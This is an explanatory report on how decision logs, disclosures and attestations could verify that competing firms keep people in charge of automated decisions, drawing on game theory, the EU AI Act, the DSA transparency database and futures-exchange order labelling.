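# Audit logs, disclosures and attestations for monitoring how far rivals have automated their decisions

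## What would show that people still make the decisions?

Banks, insurers, trading firms, hospitals and armed forces fully or partly automate many of their decisions. This saves time and wages, but may remove a person who understood the case and could have decided it differently. Some organisations would keep that person if their competitors did the same. But competitors can't see how each other's decisions are made, and an applicant refused by an experienced loan officer gets the same letter as one refused by a program.

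Three kinds of evidence could show whether people still make the decisions. A decision log records each decision at the time it is made, including who or what made it and the inputs used. A disclosure is a firm's or state's statement about its own conduct. An attestation is a statement, signed by a person, an auditor or a device, that something is true. Stock exchanges, airlines, accountants and arms inspectors relied on such evidence long before AI became a concern, and they learned a good deal about how people evade it.

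Suppose two competing lenders, A and B, each handle 1,000 applications a day and refuse 400 of them. Both have promised that a person decides every refusal, but both own software that could refuse applications more cheaply without one. Neither can see how the other makes its decisions. Whether A keeps its promise depends partly on whether it believes B is keeping its own.

### The value of knowing what a rival does

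Suppose the two lenders face these payoffs, with A's given first:

| | B keeps human oversight | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human oversight | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A automates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two competing lenders do best when both keep people in charge of decisions, perhaps because careful refusals bring fewer lawsuits and less hostile regulation for the whole industry. If only one keeps its staff, it alone pays for them and loses business to its cheaper rival.

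A estimates that B will keep oversight with probability p. A's expected payoff is 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p if it also keeps oversight and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it automates. Keeping oversight is therefore better for A only when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. A lender that thinks its rival is as likely to automate as not will automate (2.5 against 2), although it would prefer that both keep their staff.

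Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one can leave to chase a hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a hunter 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting alone, so staying is the better choice only if the chance that the others stay is above 3/4. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both stable outcomes, and the hunters need some trust to reach the first, which is better for them all.

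Evidence about the rival can supply that trust. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) applied the stag hunt to rival states. He argued that inspection helps when each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, even though no inspection can guarantee what the other side will want later. Jervis also pointed to how much a side loses when the other lets it down. If a lender that kept oversight while its rival did not got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, and weaker evidence would be enough. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, since each side can watch the other and lose little at each step. Lenders who refuse 400 people every day are well placed to divide a bargain this way.

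Visibility can also lead A to automate, because p falls to zero if A sees clearly that B has automated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of the race to artificial general intelligence, also makes the effect of monitoring depend on what it reveals. Uncertainty about a rival's progress pushes each player to deploy early, and reliable monitoring relieves that pressure when it confirms that the rival is still far from being able to deploy.

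### Promises and observed conduct

The game theorist Robert Aumann thought that a lender's promise to keep oversight would carry no information. If B secretly means to automate, B gets 3 when A keeps oversight and 2 when A does not, so B wants A to believe the promise. An honest B also wants A to believe it, so B would make the promise either way.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. In a version of the game with a threshold of exactly 2/3, pairs reached the best joint outcome 21% of the time without messages and 84% of the time when one player could first send a written statement of intent. So Aumann's argument did not describe how these people behaved. It was more accurate when Charness made senders choose their move before writing the message, as results were then much closer to those without messages.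 That variation matters for disclosure because a lender's statement about last year's refusals describes a choice it has already made.

The other possibility is to observe what a partner actually did. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, gave some players a promise from their partner and showed others their partner's previous move against someone else. In their stag hunt, players cooperated 61% of the time with neither, 84% with promises and 76% with observation. Observation raised cooperation, but no more than promises did in this game, where the players' interests largely agreed. Unlike any lender's log, it was also free and always accurate.

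### When automating alone pays best

The result changes if the lender that automates alone gets 5 instead of 3, because it wins so many of its rival's customers. Keeping oversight is still worth 4p, but automating is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Keeping oversight is the better choice only if p exceeds 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if A is certain that B will keep its promise, A gains by breaking its own. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information about the rival does not solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a control, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative. In Duffy and Feltovich's version, observation and promises each raised cooperation from 22% to 40%, so most choices were still uncooperative.

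*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an economic route into this position. In its model, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, so every firm sells less. A firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves but, among N equal firms, bears only 1/N of the resulting loss in sales. If the saving exceeds that share, automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. The model assumes that every firm understands this. Non-binding agreements fail in the model, and of the six policies compared, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the incentive.

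Their firms choose only once, but real competitors meet again. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with a 60% chance of another round after each one and lets players punish a defector by never cooperating again. Two punishers have an expected payoff of 7.5 each. A constant defector who meets a punisher expects 7, while the punisher expects 4, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. This is again a stag hunt, with a threshold of 2/3. But a player can punish a defection only if it detects it.

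For the lenders, detection must therefore lead to a penalty. If a regulator catches a cheat with probability q and imposes a fine F, in the same units as the payoffs, cheating on an honest rival yields 5 − qF. This is less than 4 only if qF exceeds 1, so with a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine must be more than 4. The rival can also impose the penalty. If A discovers in time, with probability q, that B has automated, A automates as well and both get 2. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q, which is below 4 if q exceeds 1/3. A's threat is believable because automating gives A 2 instead of 0.

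Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a similar game for two countries that agree to pause advanced AI development and could secretly resume. There a detection chance of about 32% is enough. Gan's payoffs are assumptions, like the lenders', so the closeness of the two figures confirms nothing. The conditions attached to the result are more instructive:

- The monitoring must cost each side no more than it gains from the agreement. For the lenders that gain is 4 − 2 = 2.
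- Deterrence at the minimum level is a matter of incentives only. A country that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68% of the time.
- Mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so each side must still expect the other to comply.

In the lenders' example, detection with a penalty turns the dilemma back into a stag hunt, where each lender's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With q at 1/2, a lone cheat expects 3.5 and a lone keeper expects 1. Keeping oversight is the better choice when 4p + (1 − p) > 3.5p + 2(1 − p), which again means p > 2/3.

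### What counts as a person deciding

The automation level of a decision is how much of it machines carry out, from advising a person to acting with no person involved. Practitioners usually describe it by where the person stands in relation to a loop. With a person in the loop, the lender's program proposes a refusal and nothing happens until a loan officer approves it. With a person on the loop, the program sends out refusals while an officer watches and can step in. With people out of the loop, the program refuses applicants without anyone taking part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over" the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. For the individual applicant, this is the same as having no person involved. The lenders' promise permits only decisions with a person in the loop.

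Where a person is in the loop now, that may change. Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called this the current default, but many expected a move to people on the loop as confidence in the systems grows.

Knowing a person's position is little help in knowing what they do there. Human involvement means that a person takes part in a decision, whether or not they affect the outcome. Human oversight is involvement in which the person understands the matter and has the time and power to change the outcome. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines oversight of AI research as understanding a process and having informed control over it.

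Working hours show the gap between the two. Suppose a proper review of a refusal takes 12 minutes. Then 400 refusals take 80 hours, which is one eight-hour day for ten loan officers. If lender A employs ten officers and lender B employs one, B's officer has 72 seconds per file to finish in the same day. Both lenders can truthfully report that a person approved every refusal, and both logs will show a name beside each decision. But B's officer is almost certainly rubber-stamping, which means approving the machine's proposals without examining them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes this decay of case-by-case approval to high volume. On-the-loop monitoring can also fail, because attention fades when little goes wrong. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

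### Who needs the evidence

In the version of the game where automating alone yields 3, the rival must learn the truth, because it decides whether to keep its own staff based on what it believes. In the version where automating alone yields 5, the evidence must also reach someone who can impose a penalty, such as a regulator. A regulator can demand records and levy fines, but may have no duty to tell competitors what it found. Auditors get access to a firm by contract and usually pass on a short opinion. The public, including the 400 people refused that day, sees the letters it receives and whatever the lender chooses to publish.

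Some AI developers already publish figures on automating their own research, but firms have reasons to restrict who sees such evidence. Chan and colleagues propose surveying AI developers' staff about how AI contributed to high-stakes decisions, and listing the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. They rate the survey answers as highly sensitive because these would expose internal strategy, and suggest that some measures go only to auditors or key government officials. They also note that staff may want to understate AI's role.

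Five questions follow for any piece of evidence that people still decide:

1. Is the record authentic? The entry under a loan officer's name must come from that officer, at the stated time, and nobody may have changed it since.
2. Is it complete? A log of 380 refusals, every one genuine, is misleading if the lender refused 400 people.
3. Does it show oversight and not mere involvement? A name beside a decision establishes that someone clicked. Time spent, documents opened and proposals overturned come closer, though a lender can stage those as well.
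4. Is its writer independent? The lender has an interest in what its own log contains. An independent record, which someone outside the lender's control keeps of the same events, offers something to compare it with.
5. Does the party that needs the information get it? A flawless log in a regulator's archive leaves the rival's estimate of p where it was, unless the regulator reports a result that the rival trusts.

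A record can do well on one of these and fail the next. B's log of 72-second approvals may be perfectly authentic and complete.

### The chance of catching a fault

Nobody will re-examine 400 refusals a day, so most monitoring works by sampling. If a fault occurs with frequency f, and an inspector makes n independent checks, each check misses with probability 1 − f and all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore

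1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose lender B lets its program decide 5% of refusals alone, or 20 a day, and an inspector examines 20 refusals chosen at random. The chance that the inspector finds at least one the program decided alone is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Eight checks would give a 34% chance, just over the one-third chance of detection that deters cheating when the rival retaliates. A 95% chance would take 59 checks.

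These figures assume that the inspector recognises every fault in the refusals they check. A refusal with no officer's name on it is easy to spot, but a rubber-stamped refusal looks like any other. If the inspector recognises only one fault in five, the effective frequency drops from 5% to 1%, and 20 checks have about an 18% chance of catching one. The formula also assumes that the sample comes from all the refusals. If B runs its machine-only refusals through an undeclared shadow system that writes nothing to the log, f is zero in the log, and an inspector who samples it will find nothing, however many checks they make.

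## What must firms already record about human decisions?

Two EU laws require firms to keep records that an inspector could sample for signs of human involvement. Under the AI Act, firms that use high-risk AI systems will have to keep logs and show them to authorities on request. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms already publish an entry for each moderation decision, stating how far they automated it. A third law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives firms a reason to claim that a person made the decision.

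### Logs under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. An AI system in one of these products can count as high-risk because the product's safety depends on it. The Act splits the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If lender B buys a scoring program and uses it to refuse applicants, B is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the changes lawmakers made in July 2026.

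Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A log of the time, inputs and score for each loan application could well be enough, without any record of a loan officer. If B's officers approve refusals in a separate loan-management program, the scoring program's log may end before a person is involved.

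Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the exception. Logs for these systems must contain at least:

- the start and end time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last field exists because of Article 14(5), which bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Even where the check applies, the log need only identify the verifiers, who could all have approved the match without examining it properly.

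The rest of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these duties come close to human oversight as defined earlier, except that neither article sets a minimum time per case. They also do not generally require a person to approve each decision, so B could let its program send out refusals while an officer watches and still argue that it complies.

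Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to its logs on a reasoned request, and the authority must keep them confidential. A lender has no such right to see a rival's logs.

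Police must keep fuller records when they use biometric identification on recorded material. They must document each use in the case file, show that file to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request, and send those authorities annual reports. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors are not enough for work that people and AI do together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which such logs do not record. They would do little to distinguish a careful review at lender A from rubber-stamping at lender B.

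### Dates and standards

None of these logging duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the Annex III duties only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring program for years without the logs that a new one would need.

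A lack of technical standards partly caused the delay, according to Orrick. Standards matter because Article 12 leaves the content of most logs open. Two that address this were still drafts in 2025: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Only a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal gives a firm a legal presumption that it complies. If such a standard required an entry for each human approval or override, the logs would show much more about human involvement than Article 12 requires.

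### A public record of automated decisions

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, including social networks, marketplaces and app stores. When a platform removes a post, demotes a product listing or suspends an account, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons and submit a version without personal data to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The Commission's *API and Schema* lists two required fields on automation. The platform must indicate whether it detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

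The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* has shown 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, with 43% of the decisions fully automated.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first two months. The platforms classified 60.67% of their decisions as fully automated, 31.48% as partially automated and 7.74% as not automated. TikTok supplied 64% of the statements and fully automated most of its decisions, so the overall 60.67% is a poor guide to the other seven platforms.

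*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covered a shorter period, ten days in November 2023, but included shops, app stores and service platforms. More than half of the 131 million statements in its data came from Google Shopping. Four platforms, Google Shopping, TikTok, AliExpress and Google Maps, reported full automation for most or all decisions. X, LinkedIn and Booking.com reported no automated decisions.

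*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) is the most thorough check of these claims. It examined all 353 million statements from the same eight social media platforms over the first 100 days and compared them with the transparency reports that the platforms must also publish. The two sources cover periods that overlap only partly, but some of the gaps between them are probably too wide for that to explain.

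| Platform | Entries in the database | The platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 95% of removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic |
| LinkedIn | 85% of violations detected automatically | 99% detected automatically |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removed content removed automatically |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98% of removed content removed automatically |
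| X | No automation of any kind | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated |

TikTok's database entries show more automation than its report does, while entries from X, Facebook and Instagram show less than their reports do. A reader therefore can't correct the database by assuming that every platform understates its automation there.

For Facebook and Instagram, the gap may come from how their owner, Meta, interpreted "partially". Meta has people check the accuracy of its automated tools, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest that it may have counted these checks as human participation. They disagree with that reading because no person takes part in the individual removal. In the terms used earlier, Meta would have reported people who are over the loop as being in the loop.

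Other entries are implausible in themselves. X reported that it acted on every item the day it appeared, without automation. YouTube's median was 112,800 statements a day, but it reported 732,400 for 5 October 2023, almost all of them for advertisements it said it had disabled by non-automated means. At one minute each, that would take about 12,200 hours, or an eight-hour day for some 1,500 people. Perhaps a person made one decision that covered thousands of advertisements, but the entries don't show whether that happened. LinkedIn's entries are easier to believe. It reported that only 21% of its decisions were automated, and its numbers fell at weekends and over the holidays, as they would if people did the work. Its users are also less active then, so the pattern only weakly supports its report.

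*Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. It also reported significant discrepancies, as earlier work had.

### Why a firm would claim that a person decided

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

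The word "solely" in Article 22 gives lender B a reason to put an officer's name on every refusal, because B can then argue that the article does not apply. Governments also answer critics of automated systems by saying that the tool does not make the final decision. *When is a decision automated?* describes how officials defended a British algorithm for visa applications this way.

The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that when a lender refused a loan to a person SCHUFA had scored, only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an official make the final decision therefore no longer exempts the agency from Article 22 of the GDPR if that official nearly always follows the score. The EU's data protection authorities had already advised, in guidelines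 revised in 2018, that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

After SCHUFA, a count of the cases in which officers departed from the score is more useful to a lender than a list of the officers' names. The ruling gives firms a reason to collect such evidence, but also to exaggerate it.

Platforms have mixed incentives when they report automation. Data protection law may cover some of what they do, since the EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, does not rule out that a recommender system's choice of content is a "decision" under Article 22. But regulators want platforms to remove illegal content quickly, and Kaushal and colleagues observe that a lack of automation can suggest that a platform moderates poorly. The database's errors therefore come from firms without a consistent reason to exaggerate human involvement,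 whereas a lender that had promised its rivals to keep people in charge would have a much stronger reason to do so.

### The two records against the five tests

Neither record offers much assurance of authenticity. The AI Act requires providers to protect high-risk systems against unauthorised third parties, but the firm that keeps a log has the most to gain from altering it. In the public database, a secret token identifies the platform that submitted a statement but not the moderator who made the decision. The European Commission runs consistency checks, according to its *General FAQ*.

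Such checks can't establish that an entry is true. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested this on an invented decision record, changing a dissenting vote to agreement and the result to unanimous. The false record passed all four automated checks that Brandes had designed. Comparing it with a log that the decision-maker had not written would have exposed the change. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Brandes reports that some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying real records, and one described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards.

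It is also doubtful that the database is complete. X's transparency report listed 2.05 million moderation actions in 54 days, but X submitted only 466,400 statements to the database in 100 days, about one-eighth as many per day. Trujillo and colleagues could find this gap because X had published a second total. There is usually no public total to compare with an AI Act log. The log also covers only what happens inside the logged system, so a valid log can omit decisions made elsewhere.

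Both do worst on the third test, whether the record shows oversight or only involvement. If lenders had to use the platforms' three categories, A would enter "partially automated" for a refusal that an officer had studied for 12 minutes, and B would enter the same for a refusal that an officer had approved in 72 seconds. The database contains the date of a decision but not the time, so nobody could calculate from the entries alone how fast B's officer worked.

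Free text could make up for this, since platforms must describe the facts behind each decision in up to 5,000 characters. But Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping used one standard paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok used one standard sentence in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences, one for content and one for accounts.

Brandes later examined 25 statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied a date so that it could upload the statement. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its work. But the examples show that platforms can fill in a required field without giving the information it is meant to record.

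Poor reporting is partly due to the form itself. Trujillo and colleagues note that the form at first had no option for decisions that targeted an account, so platforms chose "other". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) concludes that heavy use of catch-all categories may come partly from poor design and not only from unwilling platforms. Clearly defining "fully" and "partially" automated, with examples, would take little effort and would remove one excuse for misreporting.

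The monitored firm writes both records, so neither is independent. Comparing a platform's statements with its transparency report can show that at least one is wrong, but not which. The AI Act offers a modest improvement where a lender runs its scoring program on the provider's servers, because the provider then holds logs that the lender can't quietly edit. However, the provider also depends on the lender for its fees.

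The two regimes differ most on the last test. Anyone can download the platforms' statements, so TikTok can see within days what YouTube reports about automation. A rival can learn what an AI Act log shows only if an authority requests the log, examines it and publishes a finding, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what that finding can contain. Lender A could learn that the authority had fined B. If A heard nothing, it could not tell whether B had passed an inspection or had never had one.

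## What did markets learn from labelling orders manual or automated?

Since June 2011, anyone sending an order to the futures exchanges of CME Group, a Chicago company, has had to mark whether a person or a program submitted it. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil or wheat, at a set price on a later date.) Nobody can trade there without sending an order, and the exchange keeps its own copy of each one, whereas the logs that the AI Act requires stay with the firm that writes them.

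### The main schemes

CME's label is a single field, the manual order indicator. Traders also call it tag 1028, after its number in FIX, a message format that many trading systems share. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines a manual order as one that an individual enters directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and that goes to the exchange in full and immediately. An automated order is one that a system generates or routes without human intervention. Each order also needs an operator ID, which belongs either to one person or to the team running an automated system. Team members may use the team ID only for automated orders and must enter manual orders under a personal ID. ICE Futures U.S., a competing exchange, has required the same label since October 2022.

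A 2013 German law on high-frequency trading required exchange members to mark algorithmic orders and also to identify the algorithms behind them. The EU extended this approach to all its markets in 2018 through MiFID II, its main law on financial markets. RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), covers the reports that firms send to regulators after each transaction. One field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for its execution. A companion regulation, RTS 24, requires the same two fields in the order records that trading venues keep for regulators, including orders that never led to a trade.

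Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), an investment decision algorithm chooses what to buy or sell. An execution algorithm determines how to carry out that choice, for instance by splitting a large purchase into small orders. The regulation's chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* requires firms to record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. That record can matter more than the label on any one order, because a person who changes an algorithm may affect thousands of trades.

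In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges and brokers in 2012 to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that tracks each order for shares or listed options from its origin, through every broker that handles it, to its execution or cancellation. The database records much less about automation. Its manual flag separates orders that a broker received by telephone, for example, from those that arrived electronically, but an order that a person typed and one that an algorithm composed can both count as electronic. It also has no equivalent of the EU field that identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

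### One order, several records

Suppose a trader at an investment fund types an order to buy ten crude oil contracts on CME.

1. The trader's software labels the order manual, adds the trader's operator ID and saves a copy. The times must be precise to at least a millisecond, and the trader must not be able to change them.
2. A clearing member, the firm that guarantees the trader's connection to the exchange, must make sure that someone keeps this record for at least five years. CME also expects it to verify that its client fills in the manual indicator correctly.
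3. CME's trading system stores the order and replies to it. The trader's software must log the replies too. If the reply is a rejection, the log entry must again include the manual indicator, according to CME Group's *Execution Report*.
4. A seller's order matches the trader's. The seller's software logs its own side, and the clearing house records the trade for the clearing members on both sides.
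5. CME's investigators can demand the trader's log in a standard format and compare it with the exchange's copy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, can examine the exchange's data.

If the fund deletes the order from its log, the exchange still has a record of it. To hide the trade completely, the fund would also need help from the exchange, the clearing house and the seller, who wants to be paid. The Consolidated Audit Trail likewise checks brokers' records against each other. When one broker reports sending an order to another, the second must report receiving it, and unmatched reports are flagged as errors.

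The exchange's copy is therefore an independent record, and strong evidence that the fund's log is complete and unaltered. It is very weak evidence that the label is true, because the trader's side supplies the manual indicator and everyone else copies it. A false label will match in every record, and the seller can't correct it because trading is anonymous and neither side sees the other's label.

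Exchanges differ in who sets the label. CME Group's *Upcoming CME Direct Excel Order Entry Update* (2021) told customers who send orders from a spreadsheet to supply the value themselves. ICE automatically labels every order from its web and mobile screens as manual, according to guidance from ICE Futures U.S. (2026). Orders from a program that imitated a person's mouse clicks on the web screen would therefore be labelled manual. ICE forbids traders to let an automated system use their IDs, but it can enforce that rule only if someone notices the violation. ICE accepts orders that arrive through other connections without a label, but may investigate them later.

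Matching also works less well for block trades, which two parties negotiate privately and report to the exchange afterwards. The exchange's system doesn't time these trades itself, as it does ordinary orders. In April 2024, the broker Marex Financial agreed to pay $25,000 to settle charges over several block trades. ICE Futures U.S.'s *Settlement of Charges Against Marex Financial* (2024) describes trade reports with wrong execution times and employees who shared the firm's IDs with a customer. Marex neither admitted nor denied the charges.

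### When a person clicks on a program's proposal

The US and EU labels give different amounts of information when people and programs share the work.

| How the order comes about | CME and ICE label | EU decision field | EU execution field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trader chooses the trade and types the order, which goes out at once | Manual | Person | Person |
| A trader chooses the trade and an algorithm splits and releases it | Automated | Person | Algorithm |
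| A program composes the order and a person clicks to release it | Disputable | Algorithm, if it made the choice | Depends on who chose how to execute it |
| A program composes and sends the order | Automated | Algorithm | Algorithm |

The order in the third row is difficult to classify. CME counts any order that a computer system generates as automated, which seems to include this one. But a person clicks a mouse to send it and it goes out at once, as a manual order should. CME Group's *Point of Order Origination* adds to the doubt by defining automated orders as those generated without direct human interaction, because a click is arguably direct human interaction. ICE describes a manual order as one that an individual "button pusher" submits and that no algorithm then alters or delays, and this order easily fits that description.

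Lender B's officer, who approves each refusal in 72 seconds, also does little more than push a button. The manual indicator shows at most that a person was involved in the last step. It was designed to show how an order entered the market, and a trader's reasons hardly matter for that purpose.

The EU's decision field is more relevant to human oversight because it records who chose the trade, not who sent it. If a program chose the trade, the field should contain the code that identifies the program, even when a person clicked. However, the firm fills in the field. A trader who accepted a proposal after a glance may sincerely believe they made the decision, and no other party has a record that could disprove it. When a person and an algorithm both take part in the execution, RTS 22 lets the firm determine which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance.

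### What happens to firms that mislabel orders

CME treats a wrong label as a reporting fault. CME Group's *Summary Fines for Reporting Infractions* (2013) set fines of up to $10,000 per offence for firms and $5,000 for individuals, and allowed staff to send a warning letter for a first offence. In 2014, the CFTC reviewed how CME enforced its audit-trail rules. CME then limited its discretion to be lenient, which JD Supra's *A Signal of Things to Come* linked to the regulator's concerns. CME Group (2020) gave a range of $1,000 to $10,000 per offence for firms.

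Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, paid the maximum fine in September 2023. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023) found that the broker had sent inaccurate manual indicator values between January and March of that year. It had also used operator IDs that each represented several people, and could not demonstrate that it had effectively monitored an automated system while the system was running. The notice doesn't state how many labels were wrong, or whether automated orders were labelled manual or manual orders were labelled automated.

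Fines for other faults in these records have been similar or smaller:

- In June 2021 CME fined Deutsche Bank $1,000 for gaps in its audit trail in May 2018, three years earlier, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021).
- In a notice that took effect in April 2024, ICE fined Deutsche Bank $10,000 under a rule that covers trader IDs, account numbers and the manual indicator. FX News Group's *Deutsche Bank gets a slap on the wrist* does not specify which of them was wrong.
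- In June 2024 CME fined Citigroup $1,000 because its registrations of operator IDs were not current and accurate, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2024).

Penalties are heavier when someone uses a false identity while committing other misconduct. National Law Review describes a trader who used colleagues' IDs in late 2015 to place large orders without intending to trade. The trader also refused to answer some of the exchange's questions, and received a $100,000 fine and a three-month suspension.

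The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, found that Dash Financial Technologies had filed 84,001,091 reports with an inaccurate code for how it routed an order. FinanceFeeds' *FINRA fines Dash Financial Technologies over inaccuracies related to Reportable Order Events* lists hundreds of millions of other faulty entries. Errors on this scale more likely came from badly configured software than from deliberate lies.

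Lofchie's *Broker Settles FINRA Charges for Mismarking Order Tickets as Unsolicited* describes the other case, in which a single broker marked 1,399 order tickets "unsolicited", meaning that the customer had thought of the trade. The broker had recommended the trades. A recommendation brings duties towards the customer that an unsolicited order does not, so a broker can gain from the wrong label. A regulator can check the label by asking the customers, who know whose idea the trade was, whereas an applicant refused by lender B does not know whether the decision was automated.

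Fines as small as the exchanges' would not deter lender B, which employs one officer where lender A employs ten. If each officer costs $250 a day, B saves $2,250 a day, or $135,000 over a quarter of 60 working days. Interactive Brokers paid $10,000 for a quarter's violations. The exchanges permit both manual and automated trading, so traders usually have little to gain from a false label, and small fines may be enough to make them careful.

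### What other industries could copy

A lender could easily adopt some of the markets' rules. It could give each officer a personal ID, forbid sharing IDs, and give its program a separate one. Its log could record who proposed a refusal separately from who approved it, as the EU does for orders, and list every change to the program's refusal threshold. The log could also record when an officer opened a file and when they clicked. CME's precise timestamps would reveal little about a trader's attention unless the software also recorded when it displayed a proposal.

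A label is also more likely to be right when someone else's money depends on it. CME requires a separate code for how an order was handled, and CME Group's *Clearing Processing for iLink Order Handling Flag "TAG 1031"* (2019) says the code is meant to help process brokerage charges. A customer who pays too much because of a wrong code has a reason to complain. Nobody outside lender B loses money directly when B overstates its officer's role.

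The shared venue is much harder to copy. An order has no effect until it reaches the exchange, but a lender can refuse a loan just by sending a letter. At most, a credit bureau may have a record that the lender checked the applicant. If B checked every applicant, comparing the bureau's count with B's log could reveal missing refusals, but not who decided them. Some decisions do need an outsider to complete them. Another bank must receive a transfer, and a pharmacy must fill a prescription, so either could keep an independent record. But a hospital can decide not to treat someone without involving an outsider.

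In *CP25/32*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed that trading venues should no longer have to identify the individuals behind investment and execution decisions in the reports they file for some of their members. Katten's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting* explains that this requirement had discouraged participation and caused frequent errors. The FCA also proposed to cut the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52, and planned to publish final rules in the second half of 2026.

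Rival traders don't see the labels. Exchanges publish prices and quantities without indicating whether a person or a program sent each order. Disciplinary notices name only the firms that an exchange has caught.

Regulators can, however, publish totals that show how far a whole market has automated without exposing any one firm's methods. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019), two CFTC economists, used CME transaction data to compare the two years to October 2016 with the two years that followed. The automated share of trading volume rose from 54.1% to 67.6% in metals, from 57.5% to 66.5% in energy and from 82.7% to 84.4% in currencies.

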